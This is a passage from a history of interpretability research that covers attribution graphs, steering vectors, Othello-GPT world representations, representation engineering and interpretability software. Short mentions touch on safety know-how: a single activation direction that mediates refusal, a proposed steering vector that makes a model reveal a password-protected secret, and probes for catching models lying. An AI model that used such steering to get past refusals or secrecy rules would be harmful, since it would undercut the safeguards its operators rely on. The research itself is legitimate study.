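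In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital city. Together, these two groups of features activated others that promote "Austin". A weaker path led straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model also used an association between the two cities.

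To test the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a form of activation patching, applied to the transcoder's learned features. The result confirms that the model finds the state first and then its capital, and that the second step also works for other states.

The method has serious gaps. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph does not show why a head attended to one word and not another. The corrections may also contain important parts of the computation that nobody has interpreted. Each graph is therefore a partial account of what a model does on one prompt, which is far less than pseudocode for the whole model.

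Even so, it is hard to see why anyone would build a transcoder unless they wanted to know how a layer computes its output. Detecting misuse or changing a model's tone requires only a direction, not millions of learned features joined by calculated contributions. Geiger's group did want algorithms, but it tested whether a network followed one that people had already written down. Attribution graphs are meant to find an algorithm when nobody has a candidate, which was the aim of *Zoom In*. No outside group is known to have published the same method independently. That is weak evidence on its own, but together with the method's purpose it makes a good case that circuit tracing needed the reverse-engineering programme or one very similar.

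### Reinvention or renaming?

In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, accused AI safety researchers working on interpretability of reinventing or renaming several existing lines of research. Casper blamed their isolation. They worked in a few closely connected places, and senior people often advised newcomers to start a project instead of reading the literature. Circuits were only one of the 21 topics in an interpretability survey Casper had co-written.

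Casper's main example was superposition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had been studying "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and by 2020 there was a large literature on disentangling them. According to Casper, *Zoom In* mentioned that literature without citing it and introduced the word "polysemantic" for much the same phenomenon. In 2016, Arora and colleagues had already described words as polysemous and their vectors as superposed. As a result, two groups of researchers were working on one problem under different names. Casper acknowledged that *Toy Models of Superposition* discussed earlier work much more thoroughly.

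Casper also thought that "contrastive probing" would have been a better name for Contrast-Consistent Search, whose developers had not engaged with the literature on probes. Casper's most far-reaching criticism concerned circuits. To explain a network, a researcher has to guess a program that behaves like the network, then test the guess. Computer scientists have studied the guessing step for decades as program synthesis, and know it becomes extremely hard for large programs. Casper argued that circuits researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks so simple that a person could write the program. Causal scrubbing would help only with testing a guess, so Casper concluded that the field needed to automate the guessing.

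One reader replied that reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable and that Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for it. Casper asked for a stronger version, and the history of SAEs suggests one. Sparse coding of a transformer's activations was available from 2021, but it attracted much more work after Anthropic's team presented superposition as the main obstacle to understanding networks. The new framing gave people a reason to use an old method, but that doesn't refute the charge that it left out earlier researchers who deserved credit.

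Another reader thought it was much too strong to call circuits research a reinvention of program synthesis. The reader argued that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can pay off in many ways that are hard to predict, and that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that helped with real ones. Casper found this plausible but vague, and replied that toy problems should at some point lead to tools that engineers prefer to the alternatives, but six years of circuits research had shown no clear trend in that direction.

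Later events partly support both of them. A network with five features and two dimensions helped lead to SAEs with 34 million features within two years. Attribution graph software has automated some of the guessing by proposing which features matter and how they are connected, although people still have to group the features and decide what they mean. But Casper demanded tools that outperform the alternatives on practical tasks, and recovering part of an algorithm does not meet that demand.

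## 2022–2023: Steering vectors in language models

In 2019 researchers could change a face in an image with one fixed vector, but to steer a language model they had to compute new gradients for every token. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) replaced those gradients with a single vector for each sentence. Subramani and Peters, both at the Allen Institute for AI, and Suresh wanted to control what a model writes. They suspected that a pretrained model already contains the information needed to produce any given sentence.

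### One vector for each sentence

They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For a target sentence x with T tokens, they looked for the vector z that makes the sentence most probable when the model adds z to its activations at a chosen layer:

ẑ = argmax over z of Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z), summed over t = 1, …, T

They started from a random z and improved it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. Then they gave the model only z and a start-of-sentence marker, and compared its output with the target.

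The 256 test sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. Scores are in BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases and gives 100 for an exact copy. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 scored between 99 and 100, even when the model received them only at the first position. Vectors added to the embedding scored 34, and those added just before the unembedding matrix scored 7. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, eight different random starts all led to vectors that worked. The average of a sentence's eight vectors also reproduced the sentence almost perfectly.

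Subramani and colleagues then found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from restaurant reviews, subtracted one mean from the other, and added a multiple λ of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. With λ = 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Making a positive sentence negative was harder. "The taste is excellent!" turned into a repetitive string about bitterness at λ = 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" only at λ = 2. The method did about as well as models that other groups had built for changing sentiment, and it remained competitive with only ten examples of each kind.

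This method applied the smile vector's formula to vectors found by optimisation. Changing a sentence first required running gradient descent to find that sentence's own vector, so the sentiment offset could not yet steer whatever text a model was generating.

### The cheese vector

Alex Turner and colleagues came to steering through shard theory, a theory of motivation that Turner had helped to develop. According to the theory, a trained agent has many partial goals, or "shards", rather than a single overarching one, and each becomes active in certain situations. The network's weights store the shards, while its activations represent the present situation and so determine which shards are active. If that is right, changing the activations should switch a goal on or off without retraining.

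In March 2023 the team reported testing a network that another group had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese had always been in the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right.

The team ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and subtracted the second picture's activations from the first's at a layer about halfway through the network. If the activations were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the "cheese vector" would be (1, 1). The real one had 32,768 numbers. When the researchers subtracted it from the network's activations at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

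At the starting square this result is trivial, because the subtraction simply restores the activations for a maze without cheese. But the vector also worked at other squares, and in other mazes that had cheese in the same place. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it did little, so it did not simply control how strongly the mouse pursued cheese. Turner next made a "top-right vector", which drew the mouse to that corner when added, and found that the two vectors could be used together.

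Turner took the idea from work on "truth vectors", presumably Contrast-Consistent Search and related probes. The team also deliberately tried quick experiments before reviewing any literature, so they may well have reinvented a method that image researchers had used since 2015. Elsewhere in the project, they borrowed from the reverse-engineering programme. To confirm that certain channels in the network tracked the cheese's position, they swapped activations between mazes, as in causal scrubbing. Steering had helped them find those channels, because they had looked in the layer where the cheese vector worked best.

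The team conjectured that equally simple arithmetic could change important properties of other models. For example, one might subtract a model's activations for unkind answers from those for nice answers, then add the difference as a "niceness vector". *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study building on the maze experiments, says they led to the steering of language models.

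### "Love" minus "Hate"

Two months later Turner's team moved to the largest GPT-2 model. They called their method activation addition, and used it to make the model continue "I hate you because" in a loving way.

1. Run the model on the word "Love" and record the residual stream at each token position just before layer 6.
2. Do the same for "Hate". The model splits this word into "H" and "ate", so pad "Love" with a space to make the two texts equally long.
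3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and multiply by 5.
4. Run the model on "I hate you because" as far as layer 6, add the result at the matching positions, and let the model finish.

At position t the edit is

hₜ ← hₜ + 5(hₜ^Love − hₜ^Hate)

Every text begins with the same marker, whose activations cancel in the subtraction, so the edit changes only the positions of "I" and "hate". It affects later tokens when the model attends to these two. The unsteered model continued the prompt with "you're a coward", and the steered one with "you're a wonderful person". For most of their examples the team picked the best of three outputs, which makes the method look somewhat better than it was.

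The method was also unreliable. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced rather unloving text. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but not when the words were in lower case. The team searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model speak French, and they could not get the model to follow a conditional instruction, such as adding a special phrase after every mention of a goose.

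The team tested whether adding the vector was merely equivalent to adding an extra word to the prompt. They took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", which the model computes before any layer has run, and added it at layer 20. The text became little or no angrier. Adding the difference between the two words' activations at layer 20 did make it angrier, so the first 20 layers must have contributed something that the embeddings lack. A random vector of the same length had no obvious effect on the tone.

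### The wedding test

Striking examples are easy to select, so the team also measured how steering changed the model's predictions for text that it had not written. GPT-4 supplied essays on trends in the wedding industry and in shipping. The researchers computed GPT-2's perplexity for each sentence, with and without steering. For a sentence of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

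The steering vector was the activations for "weddings" minus those for a space, added before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1. For comparison, the team put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence without adding the vector. The table gives perplexity divided by its normal value, so 1 means no change and a lower value means the model assigns the sentence a higher probability.

| Change | Text about weddings | Other text |
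|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Prepending the word | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Adding the vector made a typical token in the wedding text about 14 per cent more probable, and the model predicted other text as well as before. Prepending the word instead helped nearly as much on the wedding text but made the other text harder to predict.

The test shows that adding the vector is not equivalent to adding the word, but it is much weaker evidence about whether steering is better than prompting. The team acknowledged that a competent prompt writer would write an instruction rather than put the bare word "weddings" in front of an article on shipping. The outcome also depended on the layer, since adding the vector before layer 9 noticeably disrupted the model's predictions for the shipping essay.

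### How new was it?

Turner's team credited Subramani and colleagues with being the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations, and claimed only to be the first to do it without optimisation. They listed word vectors, smile vectors, Upchurch and colleagues' edited photographs, Goh's atoms, and Plug and Play Language Models as relatives of their method. Its advantage was speed, since computing a new vector took two short runs of the model.

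They also said they had not needed mechanistic interpretability to understand what the "Love" vector does, because they had made it from a word whose meaning they knew. They had not expected the method to work on the basis of any theory of the model's internals. They found it puzzling that a model would keep working after such edits, and thought existing explanations, such as the idea that features are linear, were vague. But they offered their results as evidence for linear features.

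The discussion below their post included a dispute over whether activation addition was new. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked for a fuller comparison with task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had published in December 2022. Task arithmetic trains a model further on some task and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. Adding the difference to a model's weights gives it the skill, and subtracting the difference removes it. Turner replied that the two methods were very different, since activation addition changes no weights and requires no training. Another reader estimated that activation addition took orders of magnitude less computation.

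Another commenter saw all such methods as variations on one idea, which is to find a direction, by training or averaging, and then use it to change activations or weights in a vision or language model. The commenter added that averaging is more or less one step of gradient descent. This is exactly right for a linear probe that starts from the best constant guess, as the proof behind LEACE shows.

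Activation addition involved little mathematics that was not already in White's smile vector, but it was valuable as an experiment. The GPT-2 results showed that one vector, computed once, often has a similar effect on a language model in many different contexts.

### Facts, truthful answers and tasks

Other groups were adding vectors to language models in the same months. In April 2023 Evan Hernandez, Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas published a method for inspecting and editing what a model represents about the things a text mentions. They edited facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by adding a vector at a single token position. They found the vectors by optimisation, as Subramani and colleagues had.

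Jack Merullo and colleagues obtained a vector from a model's own computation. When the model answers a question about Poland's capital, it first represents "Poland" in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode, and a feed-forward layer then adds a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added that vector in an unrelated context, it turned "China" into "Beijing". Unlike the "Love" vector, this one came from studying how the model gets its answer, so it owes something to reverse-engineering, and it took much more work to find.

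In June 2023 Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and three colleagues published *Inference-Time Intervention*. They noted that a model may give a false answer even though its activations distinguish true answers from false ones. They trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head to make this distinction, kept the heads whose probes were most accurate, and shifted the output of those heads in the truthful direction while the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to elicit common misconceptions from people and models, this raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. The probes were used both to choose the heads and to help supply the directions.

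Two papers published within days of each other in October 2023 described vectors inside language models that represent a task, such as giving opposites after a prompt that lists "hot, cold" and "big, small". Eric Todd, David Bau and colleagues called such a vector a function vector, while Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson called it a task vector, a name that task arithmetic also uses for its differences in weights. Both groups showed that inserting the vector can make a model do the task without having seen any examples. They wanted to explain how models learn from a prompt, and they used steering to test the explanation. Todd's group found the few attention heads that transport the vector by using causal mediation, the form of activation patching that Vig and colleagues had introduced. Steering with function vectors therefore did depend on locating a mechanism, though the technique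 for locating it came from outside circuits research.

### Representation engineering

In October 2023, five months after the dispute over activation addition, Zou, Phan and colleagues tried to turn this work into a research programme in *Representation Engineering*. Hendrycks was the senior member of the team. They based their argument on cognitive neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the connections between individual neurons and another by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They associated mechanistic interpretability with the first school, which in their view had explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones. They wanted an equivalent of the second for AI, to monitor and control things like honesty and power-seeking.

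Zou and colleagues had two further objections to circuits. Finding one takes a lot of manual work, and networks often keep functioning after losing an entire layer, which they considered incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a circuit can include backup components, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2.

Their basic method for reading a concept, which they named linear artificial tomography, has three steps.

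1. Put a set of texts into a template that asks the model to consider, say, the amount of truthfulness in each.
2. Record the activation at the last token.
3. Pair the activations, subtract one from the other in each pair, and find the direction along which the differences vary most.

Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The method needs labels only to decide which end of the direction corresponds to "truthful" and which layer to use. To control a model, the researchers added the direction to its activations or subtracted each activation's component along it, which is the same projection that INLP uses for erasure. They got stronger control by running every input twice with opposite instructions and using the difference between the two runs, which requires extra computation.

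Increasing honesty in this way raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points. The researchers also tested reading the activations without changing them. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose the right answer 29.9 per cent of the time under the standard procedure, which picks the answer with the highest probability. Choosing by the truthfulness direction raised this to as much as 69.8 per cent. But simply asking the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words gave 59.2 per cent, so about three quarters of the improvement came from asking a better question. With the 13-billion-parameter version, asking worked about as well as reading the activations for one of the three sets of example texts.

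Zou and colleagues wrote that "representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not applied chemistry", though they allowed that the two can overlap. The method's origins support their claim, since the method combines paired differences, probes and steering, and they cite word vectors, image editing and Turner's team as earlier work. They took a justification and some vocabulary from neuroscience, but the formulas were already in use in machine learning.

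Meanwhile Nina Rimsky was extending activation addition to chat models in a series of posts about making them less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In December 2023 Rimsky, Turner and four others published the method, applied to Llama 2, as contrastive activation addition. They wrote many pairs of prompts that gave the same question with different answers, one showing the behaviour being steered and the other not. They averaged the difference in activations over all the pairs and added the average at every position after the user's prompt. Turner's team had said in May that they had not yet tried averaging. Larsen and colleagues had already used a difference in means for faces in 2015.

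### My discs and yours

Of these methods, only Merullo's vector and function vectors required any explanation of how a model computes. The best evidence that reverse-engineering contributed to steering comes from a small network that plays a board game.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues asked whether language models merely memorise statistical patterns or also represent the process that generates their text. They studied Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn the opponent's discs to their own colour by trapping a line of them between two of their own. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93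 per cent before training. When the researchers removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02 per cent, which ruled out memorised games as the explanation.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, little better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues chose a square, picked a new state for it, and adjusted the activations x by gradient descent until the probe reported the altered board B′:

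x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach. They concluded that the network represents the board and that this representation is fundamentally non-linear.

That was awkward for reverse-engineering researchers, who expected features to be directions. Nanda writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Olah predicted an underlying linear representation before the answer was known, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the Othello researchers, thought the representation really was non-linear. Nanda agreed with Olah, and found the original techniques suspiciously powerful for extracting information that the network should have made easy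 to use.

Nanda spent about 20 hours on the problem in March 2023, starting with activation patching and a search for interpretable neurons. Some neurons fired on every other move. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, responded on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 white. This pattern makes sense if the network represents discs as "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, because those labels swap when the turn passes to the other player.

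A short calculation shows why the linear probes for colour failed. If one coordinate is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, a black disc gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Over a game, black discs average about zero, and so do white ones. When two classes have equal means, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, as Belrose and colleagues later proved for LEACE. A linear probe can still read "mine" and "theirs" from this coordinate. A non-linear probe can also recover colour by combining it with another coordinate that indicates whose turn it is, which is what Nanda suspected had happened.

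In September 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested the idea systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Nanda had made the discovery, and Andrew Lee ran all the experiments for the paper. They steered the model with one addition at each layer instead of the repeated gradient steps used earlier.

| Method | Probe accuracy at its best layer (%) | Errors after changing a disc's colour | Errors after removing a disc |
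|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Linear probe for black and white | 75.0 | – | – |
| Non-linear probe for black and white | 98.7 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Linear probe for mine and theirs | 99.6 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Finding a direction also let researchers trace the computation further, because the residual stream is a sum and any linear reading of it splits into contributions from individual components. Nanda and colleagues found that heads in the first layer record which squares have been played, in a direction nearly opposite to the one for "empty". In the second half of a game, however, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, presumably by some shortcut. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, so the network may use both the shortcut and the board.

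Others have confirmed the main result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports up to 99.5 per cent accuracy for "mine" and "yours", although it followed Nanda's post and so was not an independent discovery. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

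The Othello result is the strongest case for a contribution from reverse-engineering because linear probes had already failed. The researchers had 20 million games and perfect labels, and more data would not have helped a linear probe trained on the wrong concept. Patching and the study of single neurons revealed the right one. Because reverse-engineering researchers expected features to be linear, Nanda had a reason to keep looking after a published result had suggested otherwise.

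Still, the contribution has limits. Nanda learned afterwards that Haoxing Du had already made the same observation about networks that play Go, and the symmetry of Othello's rules might have led somebody to try "mine" and "theirs" without examining the network's internals. The programme supplied the right direction and a simpler edit, but Li and colleagues had already steered the same network. It's also unclear how often the problem arises in ordinary language models, where researchers usually want to steer towards a concept that already has a name, such as honesty, and can find it with simple contrasts.

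### Who knew of whom

The table shows where each vector came from and how the main works were connected.

| Date | Work | Source of the vector or edit | Connection to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Optimisation for each sentence | Built on Plug and Play Language Models and Subramani's own work from 2019 |
| October 2022 | Li and colleagues | Gradients of a non-linear probe | Compared their edits with Plug and Play Language Models |
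| March 2023 | Turner's team, on mazes | One pair of pictures | Took the idea from "truth vectors" |
| March 2023 | Nanda | A linear probe | Reanalysed Li and colleagues' network |
| May 2023 | Turner's team, on GPT-2 | One pair of prompts | Discussed Subramani, Hernandez, Merullo, Nanda and the image editors |
| June 2023 | *Inference-Time Intervention* | Labelled answers | Shared four authors with the first Othello paper |
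| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Paired differences | Cited Turner, Hernandez, Rimsky and both of Kenneth Li's papers, but not Subramani |
| December 2023 | Contrastive activation addition | The average of many paired differences | Turner was a co-author |

There were fewer discoveries than papers. From May 2023 the groups were reading one another's work, and some researchers contributed to several of the projects. Bau worked on both Othello-GPT and function vectors. Wattenberg worked on concept activation vectors in 2017, Anthropic's toy models of superposition, both Othello papers and *Inference-Time Intervention*. The later papers are mostly refinements, and they provide little evidence about whether steering was inevitable.

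The earlier works are better evidence of independent discovery. Subramani's group wanted to control text, Li and colleagues wanted to settle an argument about what language models learn, and Turner's team wanted to test a theory of goals. Within a ten-month span, all three changed a network's behaviour by editing its activations, and none of them seems to have got the idea from another. By Merton's standard this is a multiple discovery, though a loose one, because the first two groups used optimisation and Turner's team used plain subtraction. All three could draw on older ideas, including probes and gradient-based steering, and on networks that other people had released or that were cheap to train.

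These steering methods did not all come from the reverse-engineering programme. Subramani and colleagues presented theirs as an alternative to existing ways of controlling generated text, and Li and colleagues compared theirs with Plug and Play Language Models and concept activation vectors. Turner's team was closer to the programme. They described their edits in terms of the residual stream and received feedback on the GPT-2 experiments from Olah and Nanda, among others. That feedback may have improved the work, but the cheese vector predated those experiments, and its stated sources were truth vectors and shard theory.

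Simple steering would probably have reached language models soon even without Turner's team. *Inference-Time Intervention* appeared only a month after the GPT-2 results, which is hardly enough time to plan and finish such a project in response. The team did more to speed adoption, since anyone with GPT-2 and two contrasting words could now make a steering vector in minutes.

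## 2020–2024: Software, vocabulary and researchers supplied by the programme

Turner's team could make steering vectors that quickly partly because Nanda had already written TransformerLens, the library they used to record activations in their GPT-2 experiments of May 2023. They also had the programme's vocabulary, advice from some of its researchers, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also funds interpretability research. Activation addition is therefore a good test of how much the programme helped tools that it did not invent. The answer depends on whether the team could have got something similar to each kind of help elsewhere.

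### TransformerLens and its rivals

TransformerLens loads an open language model such as GPT-2, saves any activation the user asks for, and lets the user insert functions that change activations while the model runs. This is enough for all four tools. Probes need saved activations, steering and erasure need edits, and the logit lens needs a saved activation and one further multiplication. Nanda released the library in 2022, at first as EasyTransformer, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He was frustrated by how little open software there was for looking inside models, and he wanted to keep the time between having an idea and seeing a result as short as possible. He took much of the interface from Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool by Nelson Elhage and Olah, so the library comes directly from the reverse-engineering programme.

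A reader used TransformerLens to test one of the GPT-2 results. Turner's team had reported that "Love" worked better with "Hate" subtracted. The reader ran both versions and rated the outputs without knowing which was which. "Love" alone seemed more loving 15 times and the pair 12 times, and each was more coherent 13 times. One person's ratings of a few dozen samples prove little, but Turner could support the original claim only with impressions from early testing, not an experiment.

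Turner's team had already made and used steering vectors without TransformerLens, though. They found the cheese vector in a convolutional maze network, and the library works only on transformer language models, as Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF*.

The edit is also easy to write in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, because PyTorch has "hooks", functions that run whenever a chosen part of the network runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, for example, set three neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a high value so that it completes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". This takes six lines of code with hooks and three with their library, NNsight.

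NNsight came from David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University, and Bau had already released a simpler library, baukit. A group at Stanford released a third alternative, pyvene (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). Fiotto-Kaufman's team timed all four on several models. The table gives their results for the largest GPT-2, which Turner's team had steered, with baukit's times set to 1.

| Library | Origin | Date | Time to load the model | Time to patch activations |
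|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Nanda, after leaving Anthropic | 2022 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| baukit | Bau | 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| NNsight | Bau's laboratory | 2023 | 1.1 | 1 |
| pyvene | Stanford, with Geiger | 2024 | 1 | 1 |

TransformerLens loads slowly, probably because it converts every model to a common format. That format also lets researchers run the same experiment on many models. In a comparison by NNsight's developers, TransformerLens patched activations on two newer models as fast as the other tools did. Although NNsight was one of the tools compared, its developers concluded that researchers with their own hardware should choose by ease of use and features.

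Baukit matters most of these for the counterfactual, because it dates from the same year as TransformerLens. Bau had been studying what individual units in vision networks respond to since at least 2017, before circuits research began. Pyvene grew out of Geiger's work on causal abstraction. It can collect activations for training probes, and its developers' opening example steers a small story-writing model by adding 0.3 times the embedding of "happy" or "sad" at every layer. NNsight is less independent, since its developers name Garcon as one of the two most similar earlier systems.

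Without TransformerLens, an experienced programmer in 2023 would have used hooks or baukit and lost some convenience, and beginners would have lost more. Wu and colleagues complained that existing libraries required expert knowledge for complicated interventions, whereas Nanda supplied demonstrations, tutorials and a list of open problems along with the code. My reading of this evidence would be wrong if most users of steering had been beginners, but most of the people who developed the main methods were not.

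Readers can also mistake a paper's use of TransformerLens for evidence that its methods came from the programme. The library's list of research done with it includes a study of sparse probing by Wes Gurnee, Nanda and others. Someone who counted the papers on that list would credit the programme with a result about probes, which linguists had been training since 2015.

### Residual streams and directions

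The term "residual stream" spread quickly after Elhage and colleagues adopted it in 2021. By 2024 the NNsight and pyvene papers were both using it without a citation, which usually means a term has become standard.

The concept helped to explain at least one odd result. Turner's team found that GPT-2 still wrote readable text when they added "Anger" minus "Calm" with a coefficient of 2,000, although a coefficient of 10 already made the edit nearly ten times as large as the activations it altered. GPT-2 rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. If h is the original activation, v the steering vector, c the coefficient and u whatever later layers add, then for a very large c

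norm(h + cv + u) ≈ norm(v)

The layers therefore receive almost the same input whether c is 2,000 or 20,000. At the altered positions, v far outweighs the original text and anything the later layers contribute. Other positions receive only the rescaled version, so they can function more or less normally. A reader checked this with the tuned lens and found that the prediction at the altered positions was settled at the layer where the vector was added.

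This is easier to see if one already thinks of layers as adding to a shared stream. But the additions and the rescaling are part of GPT-2's published design, and the team had found their vectors before anyone explained the result. The explanation was also incomplete, since the team did not know why a different vector, made from two sentences about weddings, wrecked the output at a coefficient of only 100.

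The idea of features as directions is much older than the programme. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the study of distributed representations to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to follow a small network's hidden state as the network processed a sentence word by word. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect steering vectors to word analogies, which are computed by adding and subtracting word vectors, and note that linguists were already doing such arithmetic before 2013 with vectors from older statistical methods.

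The citations in the steering and erasure papers mostly fit this history. Even Turner's team, which used the term "feature directions" as the programme did, cited word vectors and image generators for the vector arithmetic. The clearest exception is LEACE, which based its assumption of linearity partly on the programme's work, but erasure was already seven years old by then. The programme gave researchers a shared vocabulary for transformers and more reason to expect linear methods to work on them, which would have helped the methods spread and helped researchers make some refinements.

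### Who paid, and who gave advice

Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, have given millions of dollars to fund mechanistic interpretability, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The money and excitement drew people to the field. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, said in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability was what most excited researchers who hadn't yet started a doctorate. Some of the recruitment was deliberate. When Nanda appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), he was dividing his time between independent research and making resources to help the field grow.

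Much of this support is owed to funding for AI safety in general rather than to reverse-engineering. Turner's team, for example, was testing shard theory. A fund worried about dangerous AI could have paid for that work even if nobody had ever traced a circuit, but it is hard to see who would have given the grant without that worry.

The programme's contribution through feedback is harder to isolate. Turner's team thanked 19 people for comments, at least four of whom had worked on reverse-engineering: Olah, Nanda, Tristan Hume, who helped write *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Lawrence Chan, a developer of causal scrubbing. As a follow-up experiment, Hume suggested telling a model to keep a secret unless it received a password, then looking for an "I can't keep secrets" vector that made it reveal the secret. Turner estimated a 65 per cent chance that a competent team could do this within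 eight months. The experiment was a good way to test how far steering could go, but it assumed the method already existed.

We also can't tell from rival software what would have happened without safety money. The US National Science Foundation funded NNsight, but Open Philanthropy, one of the charities that had funded mechanistic interpretability, supported six of NNsight's developers, including Bau. Perhaps it supported them because the reverse-engineering programme had made the subject look promising. If so, the programme deserves some credit for rival software too.

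Research on model internals would have continued without any of this. BlackboxNLP, the older community's workshop, was among the most popular at its conferences from its first year. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, one of its founders, wrote that it had been the largest workshop in language processing for several years. Researchers in that community already trained probes and erased concepts. Safety funding brought in more people who wanted to control models or catch them lying, and who had an obvious use for steering and for probes that detect falsehood.

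Some researchers trained in reverse-engineering then took up the simple tools themselves. With four colleagues, Nanda, Gurnee and Nina Rimsky reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates a language model's refusal to answer. Bau, Geiger and Mor Geva joined researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as co-authors of a January 2025 paper led by Sharkey. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to name the linear probe, and Yanai Elazar, who had helped to develop INLP and amnesic probing, co-wrote a paper with Barez and others. In recent work, an author's community is therefore a poor guide to where a method came from. The origins of earlier methods are easier to trace, because people were publishing on probes and erasure before the communities mixed.

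### Did circuits research hold simple methods back?

The programme may also have done harm, by drawing talented people towards circuits and sparse autoencoders and away from simpler tools that already worked.

Some of the programme's leading figures had a low opinion of other interpretability research. In 2022 Nanda told newcomers that he rarely found insights from the academic field useful. His recommended reading included the logit lens but nothing on concept erasure or steering vectors. When a reader asked why AI safety researchers dismissed so large a field, Nanda answered that much of it judged explanations by whether people found them helpful, which revealed little about the model. He also conceded that "I'm just being a chauvinist" was a coherent explanation. The label "traditional" for the older work can also sound dismissive, though Saphra and Wiegreffe use it for their own community.

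In July 2025 Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours, "I have become a big convert to probes", and called them a simple, boring technique that actually works. He had presumably undervalued them before, and many newcomers had learned the field from him. Wiblin, the host, described a wider shift from hoping to reverse-engineer models completely to seeing interpretability as one useful tool among many. That December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind advised researchers in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to try prompting, steering and probing before anything more complicated.

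There is a more specific case from 2023. A group in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme compared several ways of finding a direction, and found that the difference in means worked well both for classifying examples and for steering. The comparison came out only as a figure in Zou and colleagues' paper on representation engineering. One of the group later wished they had published it separately, and thought that researchers had long underrated such baselines. (The same person said that directions from linear probes cannot steer at all, which is too strong, since Nanda had steered Othello-GPT with one.)

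None of this shows that prestige was the cause. Activation addition is a very simple method, yet one reader on the forum where Turner's team posted it called it the most impressive concrete achievement in AI alignment they had seen. This suggests that people there did not look down on simple methods. Dan Hendrycks read the praise less favourably and asked what it implied about the forum's ability to notice relevant progress published elsewhere.

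Ignorance of earlier work explains the neglected baselines at least as well as the prestige of circuits does. In 2023 Belinkov complained that Zou and colleagues' paper on representation engineering failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Zou and colleagues had presented their approach as an alternative to circuits, which suggests that the isolation of AI safety researchers in general is the likelier cause of the neglect.

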